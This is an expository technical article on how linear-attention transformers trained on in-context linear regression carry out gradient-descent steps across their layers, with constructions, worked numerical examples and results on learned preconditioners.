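# Gradient descent across the layers of linear-attention transformers trained on in-context linear regression

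## The regression task, attention without softmax, and two places where steps can happen

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to do a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will often continue with the right English word. Such models are transformers, which are networks that pass a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a series of layers.

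It is hard to establish what happens inside a language model during such a task, partly because nobody can define the task exactly. Linear regression is a much simpler task with well-understood solutions, and transformers can do it in context too. One much-studied explanation, at least for a simplified kind of transformer, is that each layer performs one step of gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model by repeated corrections.

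### The task

The regression version of the problem goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). A prompt holds n pairs (x_i, y_i), followed by a query x_q. Each input x_i is a vector of d numbers, and its label y_i = w⋆·x_i is the dot product of the input with a hidden weight vector w⋆. The network has to output w⋆·x_q. A new w⋆ is drawn for every prompt, so memorizing a particular one doesn't help.

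This splits the learning into two levels, which are easy to confuse because gradient descent can occur at both. During training, an optimiser adjusts the transformer's weights over a very large number of prompts to reduce the average squared error of the predictions. The weights then stay fixed, so everything the network can use about the current w⋆ must come from the n pairs within one forward pass (one run from input to output). *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as learning a learning algorithm. Ordinary least squares also takes a dataset and returns predictions, so it counts as an in-context learner too, but the transformer's algorithm is itself the result of an optimisation over random prompts.

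Garg and colleagues trained a standard GPT-2-type transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, on prompts with d = 20. Given 20 examples, just enough to determine w⋆, it reached a normalised squared error of 0.02, whereas least squares reaches zero. Given 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. Memorising weight vectors can't explain this, because a predictor that picked the best of the roughly 32 million used in training for each new prompt would still have an expected error of about 0.2. So by 2022 there was good evidence that the forward pass runs some regression algorithm, but not of which one. Much of the later work simplifies the transformer until that question has an exact answer.

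The papers that do so lay out the prompt differently. Garg and colleagues gave x_i and y_i separate tokens and scored a prediction at every position. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, put each pair into one token and score only the query:

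z_i = (x_i, y_i) for the examples, z_q = (x_q, 0) for the query.

The zero is a placeholder for the unknown label. After the last layer, the number in that position is the prediction, up to a change of sign.

Joint tokens are a substantial assumption, since ordinary text does not combine an input and its label in one token. von Oswald and colleagues tested it by training a two-layer network on separate tokens. The network's error matched that of one gradient step rather than two, and the first layer's output at each input became sensitive to the next token. They take this as evidence that the first layer copies labels next to their inputs and the second layer does the regression. But they could not get the network to train with linear attention in both layers, and had to keep the softmax in the copying layer.

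### Attention, with and without softmax

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains the standard form from scratch. In this form, a layer multiplies each token z_i by three trained matrices to get a key k_i = W_K z_i, a value v_i = W_V z_i and a query q_i = W_Q z_i. (Every token has a query vector in this sense, not only the regression query x_q.) The dot product k_i·q_j scores how closely the key of token i matches the query of token j. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for token j and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. Token j then receives the weighted average of the values.

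Linear attention, in the form that the regression papers use, leaves the softmax out and takes the scores as they stand:

o_j = Σ_i v_i (k_i·q_j).

The scores can now be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so o_j is a weighted sum of values and no longer an average. A residual connection adds this output to the token that was already there:

z_j ← z_j + (1/n) o_j.

A stack is L of these layers in sequence. Ahn and colleagues put nothing between the layers, omitting the feedforward blocks and normalisation of a practical transformer. The factor 1/n is for convenience, and the trained matrices could absorb it.

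"Linear" is slightly misleading. The output o_j is linear in the vector q_j, but keys and values come from the same tokens as queries, so one layer is a cubic function of the prompt, and a stack of L layers is a polynomial of degree up to 3^L. Regression needs this nonlinearity because even a crude estimate of w⋆ contains products of inputs and labels, and a prediction multiplies those products by the query input.

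The term "linear attention" also has an older and broader use. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used it in *Transformers are RNNs* for a method meant to make attention faster. The computation grows in proportion to the sequence length, rather than with its square as in softmax attention. Their method passes keys and queries through a fixed function that keeps the scores positive, and still divides by the total of the scores. The regression papers omit both the function and the division.

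A mask determines which tokens contribute to which. Under a full mask, every example attends to all n examples, including later ones. Under a causal mask, position i receives contributions only from positions j ≤ i, so early examples never receive anything from later ones, however many layers the stack has. GPT-type language models use causal masks because they train on predicting the next token, which must not be visible to the position predicting it. Garg and colleagues used a network of this type, while von Oswald and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues use a full mask over the examples and also stop the query token from contributing to any sum.

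### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

Suppose the current guess at w⋆ is w. The residual of example i is y_i − w·x_i, the part of its label that the guess does not yet predict. (It has nothing to do with the residual connection.) The squared error on the prompt is

R(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²,

and a step of gradient descent moves w a little way in the direction in which R falls fastest:

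w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ + (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − w_ℓ·x_i) x_i.

Each example moves the guess w_ℓ along its own input, in proportion to its residual. The step size is η, and β = η/n is the step per example. This is a batch step because all residuals in the sum are computed from the same w_ℓ. An online step instead uses a single example and starts from the weights produced by the previous examples.

More generally, a matrix A can replace the number η, so the step becomes w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ − A∇R(w_ℓ). This matrix, called a preconditioner, can lengthen the step in some directions and shorten it in others. Plain gradient descent is the case A = ηI.

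Because the labels are exactly linear in the inputs, the gradient has a simple form, Σ̂(w_ℓ − w⋆), where Σ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ is the covariance of the inputs in this prompt. Writing e_ℓ = w_ℓ − w⋆ for the error of the guess gives

e_(ℓ+1) = (I − AΣ̂) e_ℓ.

The error goes to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of I − AΣ̂ are smaller than one in absolute value. For A = ηI, this means that Σ̂ is invertible and 0 < η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ̂ is not invertible. The components of w⋆ in some directions then do not affect the labels, so no method can recover them from that prompt.

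How fast the error shrinks depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest. Long steps overshoot in directions where the inputs vary a lot, so the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the step size for every direction. At η = 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the error in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue by 1 − 1/κ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the corresponding guarantee for any smooth, strongly convex function. For κ = 100, each step removes one per cent of the remaining error in that direction, so about 95 per cent is left after five steps. An ordinary optimiser can run for thousands of steps, but only a handful are available when each step is a layer.

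A good preconditioner removes the difficulty. If A = Σ̂⁻¹, the matrix I − AΣ̂ is zero and a single step reaches w⋆. But Σ̂ differs from prompt to prompt, while a preconditioner stored in the transformer's weights is the same for all of them, so it can suit little more than the population covariance Σ of the training inputs. Ahn and colleagues contrast this with Adagrad, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to the individual problem, whereas training adapts the transformer's step sizes to the distribution of problems. Zhao adds the risk that a preconditioner learned under one covariance may fit poorly, or even do harm, under another. To do better on an individual prompt, a stack of layers would have to extract information about Σ̂ during the forward pass.

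### One step per layer, or one step per token

A stack of attention layers can take the steps of gradient descent either across layers or across tokens. If each layer is a step, all n examples act together on the same current weights, and L layers make L batch steps. If each token is a step, a single layer works along the prompt and updates a matrix, the state, at every example, so n examples make n updates before the query arrives. The formula for o_j permits both because a program can compute a sum over examples all at once or term by term. The main question in what follows is whether both computations are gradient descent, and whether they are the same gradient descent. Adding a term to a running sum does not by itself correct an error, and whether the two computations agree depends on the mask, the rule for updating the state and the number of layers.

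The token reading is the older of the two. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described fast-weight programmers, in which a slow network, trained in the usual way, keeps changing the weights of a fast network as the input arrives. In the version relevant here, each change is the outer product of two vectors that the slow network produces. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that attention without softmax is the same system, where the keys and values are the two vectors and the state is the fast weights. It also replaced the additive update with the delta rule, which updates the weights using the error on the current example. A year earlier, Katharopoulos and colleagues had rewritten causal attention as a recurrent network and noted that the recurrence runs over time, not depth. The idea has spread well beyond regression,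 and Irie and Gershman present many recent sequence models as fast-weight programmers that differ mainly in their update rule.

The interpretation of layers as gradient descent steps dates from December 2022, when the paper by von Oswald and colleagues first circulated. They give explicit weights with which one linear-attention layer changes the labels of all tokens exactly as one step of gradient descent on the squared error would, and K such layers perform K steps. They say that they build on Schlag and colleagues, but they need only plain linear attention, without the delta rule, provided that each token holds an input together with its label. They also discuss parallel work by Akyürek and colleagues, whose construction needs several transformer layers, including feedforward blocks, for a single step of gradient descent with weight decay. Akyürek and colleagues, like Garg and colleagues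 before them, compared the performance of trained transformers with that of known algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues object that matching performance leaves it unclear whether training arrives at the constructed weights.

That objection applies to any construction, including their own, and they went on to compare trained weights directly with constructed ones. Ahn and colleagues also distinguish in their theory between what a transformer can implement and what training finds. A transformer can implement gradient descent if some setting of its weights does so. Training is a non-convex optimisation over random prompts, so showing that it reaches such a setting requires a separate argument.

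## How stacked layers carry out successive gradient steps

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues carries out gradient steps by changing the labels in the tokens rather than by updating a weight vector. A linear-attention layer has no obvious place to keep a weight vector, because its tokens hold inputs and labels and its trained matrices are the same for every prompt.

### Recording a gradient step in the labels

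Suppose a gradient step changes the weights from w to w + Δw. The error on example i becomes (w + Δw)·x_i − y_i. This equals w·x_i − (y_i − Δw·x_i), which is the error of the old weights on the label y_i − Δw·x_i. Adding Δw to the weights therefore gives the same squared error as subtracting Δw·x_i from each label y_i.

The guess can stay at zero throughout the computation because each step updates the labels instead. Label i starts as y_i, which is also the residual of the zero guess. After one step it is y_i − w_1·x_i, the residual of w_1. The prompt then contains a regression problem with the same inputs but a new hidden vector, w⋆ − w_1, and the guess is again zero. Each later step is therefore a first step from zero on the problem defined by the current labels. A layer can apply the same rule however many layers came before it, so copies of one layer can be stacked.

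The query token can be updated in the same way. Its label slot starts at 0, and each step subtracts Δw·x_q from it. After ℓ steps the slot holds −w_ℓ·x_q, and multiplying by −1 gives the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the final projection matrix found in most transformers can do this multiplication.

### The weights of one layer

From a zero guess, the first gradient step is Δw = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so the label slot of token j has to change by

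−Δw·x_j = −(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j).

This is already the shape of linear attention, o_j = Σ_i v_i (k_i·q_j). The keys and queries have to be the inputs, the values have to be the labels, and the factor −η/n has to come from somewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues use the three usual matrices and a fourth, the projection P, which multiplies the sum before the residual connection adds it to the token. In block form, with the d input coordinates first, the label last and a semicolon between rows, their matrices for a scalar label are

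W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0],  W_V = [0, 0; w_0ᵀ, −1],  P = (η/n) I.

The key and query matrices keep only the input from each token, so the score between tokens i and j is x_i·x_j. The value matrix outputs w_0·x_i − y_i, minus the residual of an initial guess w_0. The projection matrix multiplies by the step size divided by the number of examples, n, though other papers write the 1/n outside the attention sum. A single attention head can update all the examples and the query together.

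Gradient descent can start from a nonzero weight vector w_0, but the query's slot must then start at −w_0·x_q. The usual prompt has a zero in that slot, which corresponds to w_0 = 0, and the value matrix then only flips the sign of the label. The rest of this section assumes w_0 = 0.

Ahn and colleagues write the same layer more compactly. They merge the key and query matrices into one matrix Q = W_KᵀW_Q, and they use the letter P for the value matrix, with no separate projection. For layer ℓ they set

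P_ℓ = [0, 0; 0, 1],  Q_ℓ = [−A_ℓ, 0; 0, 0],

and the layer's update is

z_j ← z_j + (1/n) Σ_(i ≤ n) P_ℓ z_i (z_iᵀ Q_ℓ z_j).

The sum stops at n, which leaves out the query token. The d × d matrix A_ℓ will turn out to be the preconditioner of step ℓ, with A_ℓ = ηI for plain gradient descent. The minus sign is now in the scores instead of the values, which doesn't change the layer. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) writes the same layer with +A in Q and subtracts the attention output from the token.

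The sign can move between the layer's matrices because the output depends only on their products. Any W_K and W_Q with the same product W_KᵀW_Q give the same output, as do any P and W_V with the same product PW_V. Multiplying one product by a number s and dividing the other by s also leaves the output unchanged. The step size therefore has no fixed location in the weights, and von Oswald and colleagues place it in the projection while Ahn and colleagues place it in the scores. Since two layers with quite different entries may compute the same function, comparing their weights directly can miss a match. Before comparing a trained layer with the construction, von Oswald and colleagues divide its key-query product by the mean of that product's diagonal and multiply its projection-value product by the same number. For stacks with different weights in each layer, this correction was usually not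 enough because scalings in one layer also affect the others.

### Why L layers make L steps

Lemma 1 of Ahn and colleagues extends the single step to a whole stack. Let w_0 = 0 and

w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ − A_ℓ∇R(w_ℓ) = w_ℓ + (1/n) A_ℓ Σ_i (y_i − w_ℓ·x_i) x_i.

The lemma says that the query's label slot holds −w_ℓ·x_q after ℓ layers. To prove it by induction, it helps to claim something about the examples as well. After ℓ layers,

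z_i = (x_i, y_i − w_ℓ·x_i) for the examples, z_q = (x_q, −w_ℓ·x_q) for the query.

For ℓ = 0 this is just the prompt, because w_0 = 0.

Now suppose the claim is true after ℓ layers, and write r_i = y_i − w_ℓ·x_i for the residuals. Multiplying example i by P_ℓ removes its input and leaves (0, r_i). The score between example i and any token j is −x_iᵀA_ℓx_j, since Q_ℓ ignores the labels. Token j therefore receives

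(0, −(1/n) Σ_i r_i x_iᵀA_ℓx_j) = (0, −Δw·x_j), where Δw = (1/n) A_ℓ Σ_i r_i x_i.

This Δw is exactly the gradient step from w_ℓ to w_(ℓ+1), and it is the same vector for every j. The input part of each token receives zero and stays as it was. The label slot of example j goes from y_j − w_ℓ·x_j to y_j − w_(ℓ+1)·x_j, and the query's slot goes from −w_ℓ·x_q to −w_(ℓ+1)·x_q. That is the claim for ℓ + 1. (The algebra takes A_ℓ to be symmetric. If it isn't, the step uses its transpose.)

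Ahn and colleagues prove the lemma differently. They show that the query's slot always holds its starting value plus a linear function of x_q, so some vector θ_ℓ describes what the layers have added. They then let the query be a copy of one of the examples, including its label. The two tokens undergo the same updates and therefore stay equal, so the same θ_ℓ must also describe what the layers have added to the examples. This gives a recurrence for θ_ℓ, and w_ℓ is −θ_ℓ. The last lines of the printed proof contain an extra factor of 1/n and a flipped sign, neither of which appears in the lemma.

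The induction does not assume that the labels are a linear function of the inputs. With noisy labels, or labels from a nonlinear function, the same stack still performs gradient descent on the squared error, and it approaches the least-squares fit if the steps are small enough.

### Two examples and three layers

A prompt with two examples in two dimensions is small enough to follow by hand. Take

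x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 1;  x_2 = (1, 1), y_2 = 2;  x_q = (2, 1).

The hidden vector is w⋆ = (1, 1), so the correct answer for the query is 3. In this example, every layer uses A = I, so η = 1. Since n = 2, the step per example is β = 0.5.

The layers use the inputs only through their dot products, which stay the same throughout the stack: x_1·x_1 = 1, x_1·x_2 = 1, x_2·x_2 = 2, x_1·x_q = 2 and x_2·x_q = 3. In the first layer, each example contributes its label, which is 1 for x_1 and 2 for x_2. The slot of x_1 becomes 1 − 0.5(1·1 + 2·1) = −0.5. The slot of x_2 becomes 2 − 0.5(1·1 + 2·2) = −0.5. The query's slot becomes 0 − 0.5(1·2 + 2·3) = −4, so the prediction after one layer is 4. The second layer does the same with −0.5 in place of each label.

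| Layers passed | Slot of x_1 | Slot of x_2 | Slot of x_q | Model w_ℓ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4 | (1.5, 1) | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −2.75 | (1, 0.75) | 2.75 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0 | −3.125 | (1.125, 0.875) | 3.125 |

Ordinary gradient descent on the two examples gives the same models. For instance, w_1 = (1.5, 1) leaves residuals 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, as in the second row. The next step is 0.5[−0.5(1, 0) − 0.5(1, 1)] = (−0.5, −0.25), which gives w_2 = (1, 0.75).

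The predictions move from one side of 3 to the other because the step is slightly too long in one direction. The prompt covariance is Σ̂ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5], with eigenvalues of about 1.31 and 0.19. With η = 1, each layer multiplies the error along the first eigenvector by −0.31 and along the second by 0.81. The first component changes sign at each layer but shrinks quickly, while the second loses about a fifth of its size per layer. The squared error on the examples, R(w_ℓ), falls with each layer, from 1.25 to 0.125, 0.0156 and 0.0039.

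A fourth layer would give w_4 = (1.0625, 0.875) and a prediction of exactly 3, which is correct only because the difference between w_4 and w⋆ happens to be perpendicular to x_q. A fifth layer would move the prediction to 3.03125. One correct prediction is therefore poor evidence that a stack has found w⋆, and comparing algorithms requires looking at more than single predictions.

### What the construction depends on

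The proof breaks if any of several details of the layer change.

The inputs have to pass through every layer unchanged, which is what the zeros in the upper rows of P_ℓ ensure. A residual such as y_i − w_1·x_i refers to the original x_i. If a layer also altered x_i, the next layer would combine that residual with a different input, and its step would no longer be a gradient step on R. (Trained stacks that are free to alter their inputs do so, and predict better for it.)

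The query has to stay out of the sums in a stack with these weights. Von Oswald and colleagues write that it can be included in practice when the initial guess is near zero. That is right for the first layer, because the query's value is its label slot, which is still zero, but not for later layers. After one layer of the worked example, the slot holds −4. If the second layer included the query in its sum, the query would act as a third example with label 0 and residual −4. It would add 0.5·(−4)·(2, 1) = (−4, −2) to the model, giving (−3, −1.25) instead of (1, 0.75), and the prediction would be −7.25 instead of 2.75. The prediction would also stop being linear in x_q, so no single weight vector could describe it.

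Every example must also attend to all n examples. The induction requires the same Δw for every token, because the residuals in the next gradient must all be computed from the same model. Under a causal mask, each position would get a Δw computed only from the prompt up to that position, and the claim about the examples would fail after the first layer.

Finally, the scores have to be the plain products x_iᵀA_ℓx_j, including their signs, because an example whose input points away from x_j should move the prediction at x_j in the opposite direction from its residual. Softmax weights are always positive, so a single softmax head with these matrices can't do that.

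The regression can also use features computed from the raw input. Von Oswald and colleagues place a feedforward network m before an attention layer and construct weights with which the layer takes a gradient step on the error of w·m(x_i) against y_i. The regression is still linear in the features, but the predictions can be nonlinear functions of the input. They used this setup to fit sine waves. To repeat the argument over several layers, the features would have to stay fixed after the first block, as the inputs do above.

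### Where the model is

The table has a column for w_ℓ, but no token contains this vector. The label slot holds y_i − w_ℓ·x_i in each example token and −w_ℓ·x_q in the query token. After the third layer, for example, the weight coordinates 1.125 and 0.875 do not appear in the label slots.

The vector still has a definite value, which we can recover by varying the query. With x_q = (1, 0) the three-layer stack predicts 1.125, and with x_q = (0, 1) it predicts 0.875. More generally, the derivative of the prediction with respect to x_q is w_ℓ. Von Oswald and colleagues use this derivative to find a trained network's implicit model and compare it with the model from gradient descent.

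There is also a formula for w_ℓ in terms of quantities that do appear in the tokens. Each step adds β times the sum of residual times input, so for plain gradient descent

w_L = β Σ_i (r_i⁽⁰⁾ + r_i⁽¹⁾ + … + r_i⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾) x_i,

where r_i⁽ℓ⁾ is the slot of example i after ℓ layers. In the example, the slots of x_1 add up to 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 over the first three rows, and those of x_2 to 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. This gives w_3 = 0.5[0.5(1, 0) + 1.75(1, 1)] = (1.125, 0.875), as before. The model is spread over both the examples and the layers.

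A transformer can also store the linear model explicitly. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) gives a linear-attention construction in which w_ℓ is a column of the matrix that the layers process, and each layer overwrites it with w_(ℓ+1). The construction performs gradient descent for ridge regression, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared error. Three parallel attention heads each compute one part of the gradient: the part that contains the labels, the part that contains the current predictions, and the part that comes from the penalty. After the last step, another layer multiplies w by the query input.

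This construction needs a specially designed input. Besides the data and w, the matrix must contain a scaled identity matrix, an extra 1 and blocks of zeros, and the data must already be multiplied by √η. Hagiwara traces this to the form of linear attention, which always multiplies three copies of its input together, so it needs this padding to produce a product of only two. (The paper proposes adding bias matrices to the layer, which removes some of the padding.) The weight matrices have 2n + d + 3 rows and columns, so they work for only one number of examples. For the prompt above they would be 9 × 9, compared with 3 × 3 in the construction with residuals, which works for any n once the factor 1/n is set.

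### The prediction as a matrix polynomial

Since each step multiplies the error w_ℓ − w⋆ by I − A_ℓΣ̂, and the error starts at −w⋆, the prediction after L layers is

ŷ = x_qᵀ [I − (I − A_(L−1)Σ̂) ⋯ (I − A_1Σ̂)(I − A_0Σ̂)] w⋆.

Gatmiry and colleagues derive this product, in transposed form, for untied stacks. In a looped stack all the factors are equal, so the product becomes the power (I − AΣ̂)ᴸ. This makes looped stacks easier to analyse. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an improved analysis of them.

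The formula contains w⋆, which the network never sees. To write it in terms of the prompt, let b = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, which equals Σ̂w⋆. For plain gradient descent with a fixed η,

ŷ = η x_qᵀ [I + (I − ηΣ̂) + … + (I − ηΣ̂)ᴸ⁻¹] b.

One layer produces the weight vector ηb, two layers produce η(2I − ηΣ̂)b, and three produce η(3I − 3ηΣ̂ + η²Σ̂²)b. In the worked example, η = 1, b = (1.5, 1), Σ̂b = (2, 1.25) and Σ̂²b = (2.625, 1.625). Two layers give 2b − Σ̂b = (1, 0.75), and three give 3b − 3Σ̂b + Σ̂²b = (1.125, 0.875), as in the table.

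Each added layer raises the highest power of Σ̂ in the prediction by one. This raises the prediction's degree as a polynomial in the prompt entries by two, so the degree after L layers is 2L + 1. A general stack of L layers can reach degree 3ᴸ, so with three layers the construction reaches degree 7 out of a possible 27. Its degree is lower because it leaves the inputs unchanged, and only the label slots accumulate products from layer to layer.

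If the layers use different step sizes, the two-layer model is (η_0 + η_1)b − η_0η_1Σ̂b, which stays the same when η_0 and η_1 are swapped. In the example, steps of 1 and then 0.5 give a first prediction of 4, and the reverse order gives 2, but both stacks end at (1.25, 0.875) and predict 3.375. Ahn and colleagues prove a version of this for training, showing that if every A_ℓ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, swapping two layers leaves the average error unchanged. Together with the rescaling within a layer, this means that good predictions do not determine which layer took which step.

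### The inverse covariance, and why the weights can't hold it

The sum of powers in the last formula is the beginning of an infinite series, and adding layers includes more of its terms. When η is small enough for gradient descent to converge and Σ̂ is invertible, η times the full series equals Σ̂⁻¹, and Σ̂⁻¹b = w⋆.

A preconditioner could supply the inverse directly. For the worked example,

Σ̂⁻¹ = [2, −2; −2, 4].

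A layer with A = Σ̂⁻¹ moves the regression weights from zero to Σ̂⁻¹b = (2·1.5 − 2·1, −2·1.5 + 4·1) = (1, 1) in one step. In the attention computation, Ax_q is (2, 0), and its dot product with each example's input is 2, so the prediction is 0.5(1·2 + 2·2) = 3.

But the layer has to use the same A for every prompt. If the second example becomes x_2 = (0, 1) with y_2 = 1, while w⋆ and x_q stay the same, the covariance becomes Σ̂ = 0.5·I, and its inverse is 2I. With the old A, the layer produces the weights (0, 1) and predicts 1 instead of 3. Plain gradient descent with η = 1 gets closer, predicting 1.5. For the new prompt, the matrix I − AΣ̂ has an eigenvalue of about −1.62, so if the stack repeats this layer, the error in the weights eventually grows by a factor of about 1.62 per layer, whereas plain gradient descent would halve it each time.

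Using a different step size in each layer doesn't remove the difficulty either. On the original prompt, steps of about 0.76 and 5.24, the reciprocals of the two eigenvalues of Σ̂, reach w⋆ exactly in two layers, since 6b − 4Σ̂b = (1, 1). A prompt with different eigenvalues would need different steps.

No stack of this kind, whatever its weights, can give the exact answer for every solvable prompt. For example, with one example in one dimension, the answer is y_1x_q/x_1, but the stack's output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and no polynomial equals a division by x_1 for all values of x_1. Gradient descent replaces the division with a truncated series, which is accurate for some values of x_1 and inaccurate for others.

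That leaves the population covariance Σ as a guide. Gatmiry and colleagues argue for A = Σ⁻¹ because Σ̂ gets close to Σ when a prompt contains many independent examples. The approximation can be rough for short prompts. If the two inputs in the worked example came from a population with Σ = I, then A would also be I, and the stack would be the one in the table, which is still off by 0.125 after three layers.

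## Step sizes and preconditioners that training finds

The construction works for any matrices A_ℓ. Training sets them by lowering the average squared error over random prompts, so they depend on the distributions of the inputs and hidden vectors, the number of examples and the number of layers. There is a formula for the best A with one layer, but only partial results for deeper stacks, most of them with some of the weights held fixed.

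### The best single step

Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and w⋆ from one with covariance I. A single layer predicts x_qᵀAΣ̂w⋆. Averaging the squared error over the query and over w⋆ leaves

E tr[Σ(I − AΣ̂)(I − Σ̂A)],

where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and E averages over the example inputs. This is a convex quadratic in A, and it depends on the examples only through two averages:

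E Σ̂ = Σ,  E Σ̂² = (1 + 1/n)Σ² + (tr Σ/n)Σ.

The minimum is at A = Σ(E Σ̂²)⁻¹, which simplifies to

A = [(1 + 1/n)Σ + (tr Σ/n)I]⁻¹.

This is the preconditioner in Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues. Their theorem is more general than the calculation above because every entry of P and Q can vary. They show that the prediction depends only on the last row of P and the first d columns of Q. They then split the loss into one term per coordinate of the query, each a convex function of a suitable product of weights, and check that all the gradients vanish at the weights above. So even with all its weights free, a single layer can't do better on average than one preconditioned gradient step from zero.

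For large n the formula approaches Σ⁻¹. For small n it gives shorter steps, especially in directions where the inputs vary little. The table gives the best steps for the eigenvalues in a five-dimensional experiment by Ahn and colleagues, described below, where tr Σ = 3.3125.

| Eigenvalue of Σ | Step under Σ⁻¹ | Best single step, n = 20 | Best single step, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
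| 0.25 | 4 | 2.34 | 3.73 |
| 0.0625 | 16 | 4.32 | 12.60 |

The shorter steps limit noise. Starting from zero, the first step is Ab, where b = Σ̂w⋆. Along a weak direction, the useful part of b is small, and chance correlations between the inputs mix in contributions from the strong directions. A step of 16 would enlarge both the useful part and these contributions. The term (tr Σ/n)I caps the step at n/tr Σ however small the eigenvalue is, much as the penalty in ridge regression would. Ahn and colleagues compare it to regularisation whose strength adapts to the sample size.

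For Σ = I the formula reduces to a single step size, η = n/(n + d + 1). The worked prompt has two examples in two dimensions, so η = 0.4 instead of the 1 used so far. The shorter step is worse on that prompt, giving 1.6 when the answer is 3, while the full step gives 4. But the average squared error over all such prompts is d[1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n], which equals 1.2 for η = 0.4 and 3 for η = 1. Always predicting zero gives an error of 2, so with this few examples a full step is worse on average than no step.

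The best step also depends on the distribution of w⋆. If w⋆ has covariance Σ⁻¹ instead of I, a change of coordinates turns the problem into the case Σ = I, and the best single step becomes A = [n/(n + d + 1)]Σ⁻¹. The correction for few examples then shortens every step by the same factor. Long steps in directions where the inputs vary little are worth the added noise, because w⋆ tends to be large there. The results on deeper stacks below all use covariance Σ⁻¹ for w⋆, which makes Σ⁻¹ look like a more natural preconditioner than it would be if w⋆ had covariance I.

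Theorem 1 identifies a minimum but does not show that training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that for one layer, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to the same optimum even though the loss is non-convex. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) showed that the one-layer minimum for a different data distribution also corresponds to a single gradient step.

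### A trained layer compared with the constructed one

Before these proofs, von Oswald and colleagues had compared a trained layer with their construction. Each prompt contained ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Each input coordinate was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and w⋆ was drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I. They trained a single linear-attention layer with Adam, drawing new tasks at every step. The control was the constructed layer, whose only free parameter is the step size, which they chose by a line search over 10,000 tasks.

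They then gave both layers 10,000 further tasks and measured the difference between the layers' predictions, the cosine of the angle between their implicit linear models, and the length of the difference between those models. After training, the two layers had the same loss and almost the same implicit models across a wide range of settings. The authors did not expect perfect agreement, because the trained layer's initial guess is hidden in its weights and may not be exactly zero.

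Averaging the trained and constructed weights entry by entry, after the rescaling described earlier, gave a layer with the same loss as the two original layers. Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function in different ways generally gives a bad network, so this result is much stronger evidence that the two layers work the same way than matching losses are. The trained layer also matched gradient descent on inputs and hidden vectors of a different size from those in training. With larger inputs, the loss of both rose quickly because a step size suited to the training range was too large.

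Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to act only once. When they multiplied the learning rates of both the layer and gradient descent by a damping factor of 0.75, the two losses fell together over repeated steps. The one-layer calculation suggests that damping helps because the best step to take once is longer than the best step to repeat. For their inputs, which have covariance I/3, the best single step is about η = 1.5, and it still leaves about half of the expected squared error. Repeating that step makes the error grow on any prompt where the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ exceeds 2/η, or about 1.3. With only ten examples in ten dimensions, some prompts exceed this limit. Multiplying the step by 0.75 raises the limit to about 1.8, which far fewer prompts reach.

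The experiment can't show whether training finds a preconditioner or only a plain step size. Its inputs vary equally in all directions, so the best matrix A is a multiple of the identity.

### Several layers, each with its own matrix

With two or more layers, the average error is no longer a convex function of the weights. Ahn and colleagues therefore fix P_ℓ and all of Q_ℓ except the block −A_ℓ, as in the construction, so that the stack can only perform preconditioned gradient descent. They then ask which A_0, …, A_(L−1) minimize this error.

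Their Theorem 2 shows that, for two layers, some pair of diagonal matrices is a global minimum when Σ = I, w⋆ has covariance I and both matrices are restricted to be symmetric. Rotating all the inputs together with w⋆ leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so we can assume in the proof that the first matrix is diagonal. Flipping the signs of some coordinates also leaves the distribution and the first matrix unchanged, but it flips the signs of some off-diagonal entries in the second. For a fixed first matrix, the loss is convex in the second, so averaging the second matrix over all sign flips can't raise the loss, and the average is diagonal.

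The best two-layer stack of this kind is therefore gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate and layer. The theorem does not give these step sizes or rule out that they differ between coordinates, even though nothing in the data distinguishes one coordinate from another.

Theorem 3 covers any number of layers and any invertible Σ, when w⋆ has covariance Σ⁻¹, but its conclusion is weaker. Among the stacks with A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹ in every layer, where a_ℓ is one free number per layer, some have a loss gradient with respect to all the matrices that is as close to zero as we like. The authors note that none of these stacks may have a gradient of exactly zero.

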